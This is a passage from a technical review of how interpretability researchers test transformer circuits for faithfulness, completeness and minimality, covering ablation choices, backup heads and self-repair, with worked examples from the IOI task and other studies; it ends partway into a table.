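The third circuit comes from a study of how Pythia-2.8b recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Its accuracy under resampling was 0%, far below its accuracy under mean ablation. Mean ablation of the whole model reduces accuracy to chance, about 33%. Resampling inserts activations from an athlete in a different sport, which favour a wrong answer, so the circuit has to overcome them as well as supply the right answer. Normalization wouldn't help, because the empty circuit also scores 0%. The original study aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim a full circuit, so this result doesn't refute it. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both mean ablation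 and resampling.

### What each replacement value leaves in place

On the IOI task, a component might carry three kinds of information: which name is the answer, that one name occurs twice, and that the next word should be a name. The replacement value determines which of these remain after ablation.

| Information | Zero | Mean over IOI prompts | Mean over prompts with three unrelated names | Mean over ordinary text |
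|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which name is the answer | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| That a name is repeated | Removed | Kept | Removed | Mostly removed |
| That a name comes next | Removed | Kept | Kept | Mostly removed |

Wang and colleagues used the three-name reference, which preserves the grammatical information that a name is likely to come next. The circuit's 87% score therefore measures how well it chooses between names when the rest of the model still provides that information.

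Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more reference prompts, and that averaging over only about four reproduced the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards wrong answers.

Mean ablation and resampling differ even when they draw on the same prompts, because averaging the inputs to a nonlinear function is different from averaging its outputs. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, and a later component squares that output. The later component always outputs 1. Resampling preserves this, since both values square to 1, but mean ablation replaces the first component's output with 0, so the later component outputs 0.

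Zero ablation removes the most, but it can also break a model by removing components that do nothing for the task. Suppose a head outputs 5 on every prompt and a later layer has learned to subtract 5. The head carries no information about the prompt, but setting it to zero makes the result of the subtraction −5 instead of the 0 it always was in training. A circuit that omits the head then gets a poor score for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

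Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading or inconsistent replacement "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with the constant that does the least damage, which they find by gradient descent. A constant can't depend on the prompt, so it deletes as much information as a zero or a mean does. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as a zero, 33.0% as much as a mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling from an unrelated IOI prompt. By this measure, most of the damage from the other three ablations comes from spoofing.

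Li and Janson's method also changes how good the hand-built IOI circuit appears. With mean ablation, resampling or matched corrupted prompts, they found circuits with no more edges than the hand-built one but 84–85% lower KL divergence from the full model. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower. They take this as evidence that spoofing had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was. However, a constant fitted to IOI prompts can carry anything those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the hand-built circuit may look better partly because it has less to compute.

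### A circuit that scores nothing or 60%

Gao and Gao (2026) encountered a severe version of this problem in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, which studies how Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, learns invented labels from examples in its prompt. The prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then end with a new sentence for the model to label. The metric is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (natural-log units).

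The experiment kept 67 named heads and the late MLP blocks, and replaced the output of every other head at the final position. Earlier positions ran normally, so this tests only how the model reads out the answer after processing the examples. Replacing those outputs with their means over natural text reduced the margin from +1.13 to −0.79 for rare-word labels such as "zorp", and from +0.55 to −0.88 for labels such as "foo". At −0.79, the wrong label is about twice as probable as the right one.

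The test can't tell circuits apart, so this result doesn't show that the circuit failed completely. A random set of heads did about as well, and so did keeping no heads at all. The natural-text means were 2.5 times further from the heads' actual outputs than means over the task's own prompts. Gao and Gao conclude that replacing the outputs of about a thousand heads with these means gave the late layers an input unlike anything they normally process.

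They then took reference values from prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels, and added 12 heads found in further searches. A later set of 189 heads includes others that matter when the labels are meaningful words. The table's margins for matched references are the intact values plus the reported changes.

| Heads kept | Reference | Margin, rare-word labels | Margin, "foo"-type labels |
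|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 67 named | Natural-text mean | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Random set of equal size | Natural-text mean | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| None | Natural-text mean | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 79 named | Matched mean | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 79 named | Matched resample | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of similar size | Matched resample | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | Matched resample | 0.19 | −0.14 |
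| 189 named | Matched mean | 2.76 | 1.48 |
| 189 named | Matched resample | 2.40 | 1.44 |

Normalized faithfulness, with the "none" rows as the empty circuit, is 0.02 and −0.05 for the natural-text means, and 0.51 and 0.59 for the 79 heads under matched resampling. The 12 extra heads may account for some of the increase, but a mistake by Gao and Gao isolates the effect of the reference. Their dataset stored each prompt twice in a row with different label pairs, and they first resampled from the next row. That row often held the same sentences with the same pattern of labels, so the ablated heads still carried evidence about the answer. The 79 heads therefore appeared to beat the full model by 0.49 nats on "foo"-type labels, but fell 0.28 nats short of it when resampled from a properly matched partner.

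On another dataset, the next row contained the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the same mistake lowered the circuit's score. Because the error could raise or lower the score, readers could not correct for it.

Gao and Gao regard the 189-head circuit as complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, but its margin on "foo"-type labels is more than two and a half times the full model's. They attribute the excess to omitted heads that, on balance, weaken the answer. The circuit is clearly sufficient to produce the right label, but it reproduces the model's margin poorly.

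### Whether a task has one right circuit

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit. They use a tiny transformer made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into transformer weights, so researchers know the model's exact algorithm. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

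One edge runs directly from the input to the attention head that the model uses. The head takes only the characters' positions from this edge, which are the same in every prompt. Resample ablation replaces the position information with an identical copy, so the model still works and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, so the circuit needs the edge. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

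Conmy and colleagues used zero ablation to define the correct circuit for this model, but their three search methods used or approximated resampling. Two of the methods also ablated nodes, although the target circuit was a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues made the target and the methods consistent, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly, so the earlier imperfect results had come from the mismatch.

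A commenter on the blog post objected that a clear enough question determines the right ablation, and gave the example of using zeros to ask how a model produces a behaviour from scratch. One of the researchers agreed that this was their point, so "undefined" means only that the prompts don't fully specify the question. Another comment suggested that mean activations over web text should work as well as zeros for that purpose. Gao and Gao's results show that, in practice, a reference that removes the right information can also push the model too far from its normal operation for the score to be meaningful.

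To compare discovery methods, it may be enough for everyone to use the same prompt pairs, ablation and metric, because differences in score then come from the circuits. Mueller and colleagues fix one corrupted prompt for each clean prompt in their benchmark, because a different corrupted prompt would change the task. If the corrupted IOI prompt contains a random name, for example, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random one.

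This makes the comparison fair, but the winner may still depend on the protocol. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that, for ACDC circuits in one set of test models, the worse of two equal-sized circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 8.4% of cases under resample ablation and 51.9% under zero ablation. A search can also exploit a fixed protocol. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that, under zero or mean ablation, one can ablate important components whose effects cancel, and so get almost any desired output from very few nodes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses means over pretraining data but acknowledges a stricter test, in which an irrelevant component must be replaceable with any value it took in pretraining. Early results suggested that this test would be much harder for circuits to pass.

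Some findings hold up across ablations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits of heads and MLP blocks in five models on six tasks, and the accuracy drops under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. However, they replaced only the circuit, whereas a faithfulness test usually replaces most of the model, so unsuitable replacement values can do more damage. The drops could also differ in size between the two ablations despite the high correlation.

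*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared circuits found in a protein language model using four kinds of corrupted input. The kind of corruption affected the circuits' size more than the underlying mechanism, and the circuits from one kind were mostly contained in those from the others. Repeating the test with several replacement values can therefore show which parts of a circuit depend on the protocol. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes this approach, measuring the effects of fixed sets of heads under different replacements without assuming that there is one correct circuit.

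## Completeness as agreement between circuit and model under the same damage

A circuit can reproduce the full model's behaviour exactly and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined model that contains two identical but separate chains of components, C₁ and C₂. Each chain computes the answer, and the model combines their outputs with an OR, so it succeeds if at least one chain works. A researcher who finds only C₁ and ablates everything else sees no change in the output. The circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because the model also uses C₂.

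The omission doesn't lower faithfulness because the model combines the two outputs with an OR. If the model added them instead, C₁ alone would supply half the logit difference, and its faithfulness of 0.5 would show that something was missing.

Automated searches easily end up with one chain or neither. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace this to the fact that most methods test components by corrupting them in a clean run. Suppose ACDC starts with an edge in C₂. C₁ still produces the answer, so ACDC removes the edge permanently. Every edge in C₁ is now indispensable, and the search keeps only that chain. Edge attribution patching scores each edge with all the others intact, so the edges of both chains score close to zero and neither chain enters the circuit. Restoring clean outputs in a corrupted run gives credit to both chains,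 since either can recover the answer, but it can miss components that only work together.

### The incompleteness score

Wang and colleagues' solution is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and check that they still agree. They choose a set K of components from the circuit, remove it from both, and compute

incompleteness score = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|.

F is the average logit difference. C \ K is the circuit without K, run with everything else ablated, and M \ K is the full model with only K ablated. A circuit is complete if the score is small for every possible K.

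In the OR example, suppose the logit difference is 4 when either chain works, still 4 when both work, and 0 when neither does.

| Circuit | K | Circuit without K | Model without K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C₁ | All of C₁ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C₁ and C₂ | All of C₁ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | One component from each chain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing C₁ leaves the one-chain circuit empty, while the model still answers through C₂. The score is then as large as the whole behaviour. The two-chain circuit gives the answer exactly when the model does, whatever K contains.

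When K is empty, the score is |F(C) − F(M)|, Wang and colleagues' faithfulness difference, so a complete circuit must also be faithful. When K is the whole circuit, the score is the difference in F between the empty circuit and the model with the circuit removed. Many later studies use this second test on its own.

### Three ways to search for K

A circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 subsets, or about 67 million. At one second per subset, testing them all would take just over two years. Each additional node doubles the number of subsets, so there are even more if a head is counted separately at each token position where it works. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets in three ways.

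- **Random sets.** They drew ten subsets of the circuit uniformly at random.
- **Whole classes.** They had sorted the heads into seven classes by function, and removed one class at a time. This should deprive the circuit of a key function, while the full model may have spare components that can perform it.
- **Greedy optimization.** The search starts with an empty K, draws ten random heads from the rest of the circuit, adds the most damaging one to K and repeats. They ran it ten times and kept the highest-scoring sets, including ones from partway through a run.

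It is unclear what "most damaging" meant in practice. The text describes the greedy search as maximizing the incompleteness score, but the printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own logit difference, without measuring the effect on the model. The two rules agree when the model compensates for the lost head, but differ when the head matters equally to circuit and model, because removing it then leaves the gap between them unchanged. If the code followed the printed rule, a search that maximized the score directly might find sets with higher scores. Under either rule, the highest score found is a lower bound on the true maximum.

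### Results for the IOI circuit

The random sets and the whole classes all gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. With nothing removed, the difference is only 0.46. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.)

Wang and colleagues list four of the greedy sets. Of the heads in the table, Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads detect the repeated name, and Previous Token Heads supply information that the Induction Heads need. S-Inhibition Heads then steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name.

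| Class | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative Name Mover | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Backup Name Mover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S-Inhibition | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate Token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Previous Token | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total heads | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The easier searches were unlikely to find sets like these. Each set mixes several classes, so the class test could not produce it. A random subset of the 26 heads contains 13 on average, and only 1.4% of subsets contain seven or fewer. There is therefore about an 86% chance that ten random draws would all contain more than seven heads.

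For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on their simpler circuit, which has a faithfulness difference of 0.1. It has 13 heads: three Name Movers, four S-Inhibition Heads, and two each of the Induction, Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads.

The random and class tests showed that the simpler circuit was missing components, which the faithfulness test had not detected. After the same removals, the model's logit difference stayed much higher than the simpler circuit's. For example, removing the Name Movers lowers the model's logit difference by only 5% because backup heads take over. The simpler circuit leaves out these backup heads, so it has no other heads to copy the name.

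The greedy search, however, found similarly large scores for both circuits. Adding 13 heads fixed the failures that were easy to find but made little difference to the worst ones.

### What a failed greedy test shows

Completeness is a claim about every K, so one counterexample refutes it, even if nobody can explain why removing those particular heads exposes the failure. C \ K and M \ K differ only in whether the complement of C is ablated or intact. A score of 3.09 therefore means something outside the IOI circuit strongly affects the output once those heads are removed.

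The score doesn't show what the circuit is missing. All four sets include at least one Induction Head and one Previous Token Head, so the model may have other ways to detect the repeated name. This explanation is tentative because there are only four sets and the absolute value hides whether the model or the circuit performed better after the damage. Restoring heads from outside the circuit to the damaged circuit, one at a time, could show which of them close the gap. Wang and colleagues left the sets for future work.

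A high maximum is also weak evidence of how incomplete a circuit is. If the worst case is that the circuit's logit difference falls to about zero while the model's stays intact, the score can't go much above 3.56. A circuit can reach that ceiling whether it fails on one set in a million or on half of them. This could explain why the two IOI circuits have similar greedy scores although one clearly omits more. The share of sets with high scores would distinguish them better. A researcher could calculate this share exactly for the simpler circuit, because its 13 heads have only 8,192 subsets.

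The choice of ablation may also account for part of the score. The damaged circuit has 118 more heads ablated than the damaged model, so unsuitable replacement values distort it far more. A search for large gaps may favour sets for which this distortion is severe. Repeating the test on the same sets with resample ablation would help show how much of the 3.09 comes from missing components.

### Why researchers rarely run the test

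Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that their EAP-IG circuits were complete, but they thought the test was too demanding to run and did not know how to choose sensible random ablations. Choosing them is hard because a set of ablations that disables both the circuit and the model gives a score near zero, as does a set that affects neither. The informative sets lie between these extremes, and the EAP-IG circuits had up to 2,000 edges to choose from.

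Hanna and colleagues instead ranked edges by the absolute size of their scores, so that edges working against the correct answer could also enter the circuit. This makes the circuit less likely to omit those edges, but it doesn't help with the OR example, where the edges of both chains score near zero. They still saw completeness as valuable, because many different circuits can be equally faithful, while a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be close to unique.

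Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, also avoided the test because they considered it intractable. They looked for small sets of parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone. A complete set would be both sufficient and necessary for this behaviour, so they tested these two weaker properties separately. They acknowledge that their subnetworks may be incomplete, since other parameters could produce the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues give a statistical reason to avoid the test, which is that the estimate of completeness is unreliable when too few sets are sampled.

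Among eight studies from 2025 and 2026 that evaluate circuits by these or similar criteria, only one used both random and greedy sets, and another used whole classes. Eight studies are too few to estimate a rate for the field, but they suggest the full test has become uncommon. Chen and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) all remove the whole circuit instead.

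Gao and Gao cite Wang and colleagues' criteria, but judge completeness by how well the named heads work alone and whether they keep their function on new prompts. Removing the heads that read labels from the examples worsened performance by 0.74 nats on new prompts, while removing random heads had almost no effect. This shows that the heads' importance was not specific to the prompts used to select them. The test can't rule out a redundant chain elsewhere, because it doesn't compare the circuit with the model under the same damage.

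In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) tested completeness using whole classes of heads. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI and searched for the circuit again at several stages. After three passes through the data, the new circuit had a logit difference of 11.50, compared with 11.56 for the model. Its completeness is less certain than its faithfulness, because the original IOI circuit also passed the class test but failed the greedy one.

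*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) applies the fuller test to an 18-head attention circuit in Gemma-2 9B, studying how the model continues patterns such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=" with 7. The metric is the logit of the ordinary answer, 6, minus the logit of the shifted answer, 7, so lower values mean a stronger preference for the shifted answer. The full model scores 7.17 on ordinary sums and −1.26 on shifted sums. The circuit scores 0.56 on shifted sums, so it recovers 78.4% of the gap between the model's two scores.

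For most random and greedy sets, the damaged model had a slightly lower value than the damaged circuit, so it kept more of the behaviour. The researchers call the circuit "partially complete". Some of this difference must come from ordinary unfaithfulness, because the circuit's value is already 1.82 above the model's before any damage. When the researchers removed either of two whole classes of heads, both circuit and model went back to answering 6, so no other heads in the model took over those functions.

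The researchers then looked for missing heads by adding heads from outside the circuit one at a time. Seven heads each changed faithfulness by more than 1.5 percentage points. Adding the six that increased faithfulness raised it to 89%, but adding the seventh as well lowered it to 82%. A complete circuit still has to include the seventh head, even though it works against the behaviour.

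## Completeness tested by removing the circuit from the model

A cheaper test of completeness removes the whole circuit at once. The researcher ablates every component of C, leaves the complement running, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, little should survive. Marks and colleagues apply their faithfulness formula to the complement:

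complement faithfulness = ( m(M \ C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

The ideal value is 0, where the model without the circuit does no better than the empty circuit. At 1, the model does as well without the circuit as with it.

The absolute value of the numerator in complement faithfulness is Wang and colleagues' incompleteness score when K is the whole circuit, so one ablation replaces a search through millions of subsets. In the OR example, removing a circuit that contains only one chain leaves the model's logit difference at 4, so complement faithfulness is 1. Removing both chains lowers complement faithfulness to 0.

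Marks and colleagues ran the test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m. Ablating a few features from their circuits eliminated the model's performance, even with all the autoencoders' error terms left in place. In circuits made of neurons, they had to ablate hundreds of neurons to get the same effect. Reproducing most of the behaviour took far more features, though generally fewer than 100 nodes. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test while it is still much too small to be faithful.

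Chen and colleagues instead compare the model with the circuit removed to the intact model, using KL divergence and accuracy, and count a larger difference as better. Without an empty circuit for comparison, a removal that simply breaks the model also scores well.

### What a low score can hide

Suppose a behaviour needs two components and the circuit contains only one. Removing that component destroys the behaviour, so complement faithfulness is 0 even though the circuit is missing half the mechanism. Measuring ordinary faithfulness reveals the omission, because the circuit also fails when it runs alone.

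Some incomplete circuits pass both tests. In a hypothetical model, a component S feeds two others, A and B. The model answers correctly if S works and at least one of A and B does. A researcher proposes the circuit {S, A}.

| Run | Components working | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | S, A, B | 4 |
| Circuit alone | S, A | 4 |
| Model without the circuit | B | 0 |
| Circuit without A | S | 0 |
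| Model without A | S, B | 4 |

The circuit and its complement have ideal faithfulness scores of 1 and 0, respectively. But if K contains only A, the incompleteness score is 4, as large as the whole behaviour. The simpler IOI circuit may have the same problem. It omits the backup heads but includes the S-Inhibition Heads that feed them, so removing the whole circuit could disable the backup heads too.

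General damage to the model also produces low scores. *Slaying the Hydra* reports that replacing only the output of the first MLP block in GPT-2 small wiped out performance on every task tested, including IOI, so the complement test would count that single block as a complete circuit.

Complement faithfulness can fall below 0. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablated heads in GPT-2 small using prompts with three unrelated names. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the IOI logit difference by 3.68, but ablating only the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered it by about 4.7, so the score is about −0.3. Without the circuit, the other 118 heads together push the model towards the wrong name. The behaviour has disappeared, yet the incompleteness score is about 1, because those heads still affect the output.

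Wu and Barez applied the complement test to their single-question circuits and scored the complements with NDF. The complements scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and ARC Challenge, close to the scores of randomly constructed circuits. Wu and Barez take this as evidence that the discovered circuits are necessary. The result supports a narrower claim, that the remaining edges can't reproduce the model's answers by themselves.

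However, the complements scored about equally low whichever method had found the circuit, including methods whose circuits were unfaithful. Wu and Barez explain that a circuit and its complement can both fail if neither contains a self-sufficient set of edges. The test therefore can't identify the better circuits here. NDF also gives the same score, 0, to a complement that has lost the behaviour and to one with twice the normal effect. Removing an equal number of random edges would be a useful control. If that lowered the score as much, we would learn little about the chosen edges from the original result.

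### Backup components and self-repair

A high complement score is ambiguous too. The circuit may have missed a path the model was already using, or its removal may have activated a backup. In Wang and colleagues' test, removing the main Name Mover Heads reduced the logit difference by only 5% because backups compensated. That result alone would make the heads that normally move the name seem almost irrelevant.

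Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the takeover. In their version of the experiment, removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 11%, and raised the direct contribution of the eight backup heads to the output from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The total loss was then about 0.85, a third of the original value and three times the loss when the backups were not frozen.

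Similar compensation occurs in larger models, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, ablating one layer at a time and comparing the drop in the top token's logit with that layer's direct contribution to it. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the ablation may also disrupt later layers.

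When an attention layer in the middle of the network was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6. Some of the recovery came from later attention layers, which contributed more, and the rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit but now lowered it less. The MLP blocks' compensation involves no spare copy of the ablated layer, so adding backup heads to a circuit wouldn't account for it.

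Wang and colleagues suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

Whether a circuit should include backups depends on what it is meant to explain. An account of the intact model could reasonably leave out a component that does nothing until another fails, but an account meant to predict what happens after an ablation needs it. Wang and colleagues' criterion requires including backups, because the circuit has to match the model under every removal. The IOI backups also belong partly in an account of the intact model, since they contribute 0.57 before anything is removed.

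### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues analyse omissions by examining how several inputs to the same component combine. They distinguish three cases, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates, and build a one-layer toy transformer for each. In each model, two heads, A₁ and A₂, feed an activation function that determines the output.

| Gate | Both heads on | Only A₁ on | Only A₂ on | Both off |
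|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Ablating one head in a clean run turns it off while the other stays on. This lowers the output of the AND and ADDER gates, but the OR gate still outputs 1. Restoring one head in a corrupted run turns it on while the other stays off. This raises the output of the OR and ADDER gates, but the AND gate still outputs 0.

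Searches based on ablation left out OR heads in the toy model, as expected. ACDC found one of the two, depending on the order of its search. Edge pruning also found one, depending on the starting values of its mask, and edge attribution patching found neither. When they used restoration instead, all three methods found both OR heads but had the same kind of trouble with AND gates.

The gates also explain why faithfulness and the removal test lead to different small circuits. The smallest perfectly faithful circuit needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates, but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every input to the OR and ADDER gates, but only one to each AND gate.

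Vaidyanathan and colleagues quantify the same contrast with the interaction effect, which is the effect of ablating a component in a clean run minus the effect of restoring it in a corrupted one. For either head in the toy model, the interaction effect is 1 − 0 = 1 for the AND gate, 0 − 1 = −1 for the OR gate, and 0 for the ADDER gate. Real heads can fall anywhere between these cases.

The two interventions can rank real heads very differently. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.996 between them on subject-verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On IOI with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A search that uses one intervention may therefore select quite different heads from a search that uses the other.

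Chen and colleagues address this by using both ablation and restoration. They label an edge AND if only ablation finds it, OR if only restoration does, and ADDER if both do. The two searches must return about the same number of edges. Otherwise, the larger set will include ADDER edges that the smaller one missed, and these will be mislabeled as AND or OR. On IOI, the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several Induction Heads feeding one S-Inhibition Head. The AND gates joined heads with different functions, such as the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads that feed an Induction Head.

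They then compared combined searches with ablation-only searches in GPT-2 small, on three tasks and at six circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing the ablation-only circuits, and the improvement was largest for edge attribution patching. Faithfulness was about the same overall, as expected if the ablation-only circuits were mainly missing redundant OR inputs.

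The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. Two 1,000-edge circuits can differ by at most 2,000 edges. For IOI circuits of this size, combining the interventions reduced the average difference by 21.8 edges for ACDC, 4.7 for edge attribution patching and 89.6 for edge pruning.

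Chen and colleagues attribute the greater consistency to recovering whole OR gates, because the search no longer has to pick one input arbitrarily. For edge pruning, though, they made the combined mask by averaging two separately trained masks. Averaging would probably reduce random variation even in a model with no OR gates, so the 89.6 is weaker evidence than the damage measurements.

### Backups that are silent in the intact model

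An OR gate only approximately describes a backup, because both inputs to an OR gate are already active, while a backup changes its output when the main component fails. If a backup is silent in the intact model, restoring its clean output in a corrupted run adds nothing, so even a combined search would miss it. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by any measurement of that component in the intact model.

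Their method therefore measures each head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed:

growth = effect of ablating the head after removing the main heads − effect of ablating it in the intact model

Here the effect is the size of the change in the model's output distribution. On IOI, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage lowered the figure from 94% to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed as well as on how much damage this does.

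Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads made the circuit more complete. They removed the main heads from both the full model and the circuit, measured how much the performance of each dropped, and took the difference. The difference was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the eight top-ranked heads. When they added eight random heads instead, it was 0.50.

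Choosing heads by the size of their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, reduced the gap further, to 0.18. But knocking out those heads together with the main ones did much less to reproduce the effect of knocking out the known backups. A circuit can therefore match the model's response to one removal without containing the heads that produced that response. The researcher also has to identify the main heads before using this method.

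### Pinning components so they cannot compensate

*Slaying the Hydra*, published in October 2026, ablates a set of components while holding some later components at the values they had in the original run. It calls these held components witnesses, a term from the philosophy and mathematics of causation. Because witnesses can't change in response to the ablation, they can't hide its effect.

Suppose a main head contributes 3 to the logit difference and a backup contributes 0.5, for a total of 3.5. Ablating the main head raises the backup's contribution to 3, so the measured loss is only 0.5. If the researcher holds the backup at 0.5, the loss is 3, the main head's contribution in the intact model.

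It is rarely clear in advance which components to pin, so the researchers average the effect over many sets of witnesses. Their IOI test in GPT-2 small gave these effects for the two groups of heads:

| Group removed | Nothing pinned | Averaged over witness sets |
|---|---|---|
| Main name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Without pinning, the backups appear five times as important as the main heads they normally stand in for, but pinning reverses the ranking.

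This correction did not generally produce better circuits. The researchers trained a search method to find sets of heads that do the most damage when removed together. Pinning every eligible witness worsened the scores for faithfulness, damage on removal and task specificity in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but worsened the other two. The default settings for all three models pin nothing and instead rely on removing heads in groups, which can expose a backup when it falls in the same group as its main head.

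One possible reason is that backup heads can still respond during the evaluation. Pinning favours the heads that perform the task in the intact model, but removing only those heads may cause little damage once the backups take over. Pinning also puts the model in an artificial state, where the main head is disabled but its backup behaves as if the main head were still working.

### Kill and net

The same researchers call the damage from removing a circuit its "kill" score:

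kill = ( m(M) − m(M \ C) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

Kill is 1 minus complement faithfulness, so a kill of 1 corresponds to the ideal complement score of 0. The empty circuit here has every candidate component ablated. In the main experiments, the candidates are attention heads, so the MLP blocks keep running.

To detect general damage, they also remove the circuit while the model performs other tasks. The "net" score subtracts the average damage to those tasks:

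net = min(1, kill) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

Capping the score at 1 means a circuit scores no higher when removing it pushes the model's performance below that of the empty circuit. The score also has a floor of 0, so an improvement on one task can't cancel damage to another.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on the target task and the empty circuit has 0. Removing circuit X leaves 0.4, while removing circuit Y leaves −0.8.

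| Circuit | Kill on target task | Kill on three other tasks | Average damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Y | 1.2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Y has the higher kill score but disables nearly everything else the model can do. The pattern was similar in Qwen3-1.7B, where circuits from one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill score for four of five tasks but had negative net scores on three. The method had selected many of the same heads for different tasks, so removing them often did more harm elsewhere than to the target task.

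The net score measures specificity, which can conflict with completeness. The IOI circuit includes Induction Heads, and one of the other tasks is induction, where the model continues a repeated sequence of words. Removing a complete IOI circuit would damage that task and lower the net score, so a circuit that leaves out the Induction Heads could score higher.

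## Testing whether each component is needed

A circuit can be faithful and complete and still contain parts that contribute nothing to the task. The full model is the extreme case, since it matches itself perfectly and leaves nothing out. Minimality excludes such circuits by requiring every part to contribute.

The obvious test is to remove one component from the circuit and see whether the logit difference changes. This fails when the component has a duplicate. In the OR example, every component in both chains looks useless, because the other chain still works. Wang and colleagues get around this by first removing a set K of other components:

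minimality score = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Here v is the component being tested and F is the average logit difference. A circuit is minimal if every v has a high score for at least one K. If K is the second chain, the circuit depends entirely on the first, so removing any component of the first chain lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, which gives a score of 4. If K is the first chain, the components of the second get the same score.

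Completeness has to hold for every K, but minimality needs only one suitable K for each component. Trying more choices of K therefore makes the completeness test harder to pass and the minimality test easier.

### The 26 IOI heads

Wang and colleagues found a set K for each of their 26 heads such that removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's 3.56. For most heads, K came from the head's own class, so that similar heads could not take over. For the rest, they chose K by hand. These six heads show the range:

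| Head | Class | Removed first (K) | Before | After | Score | Share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
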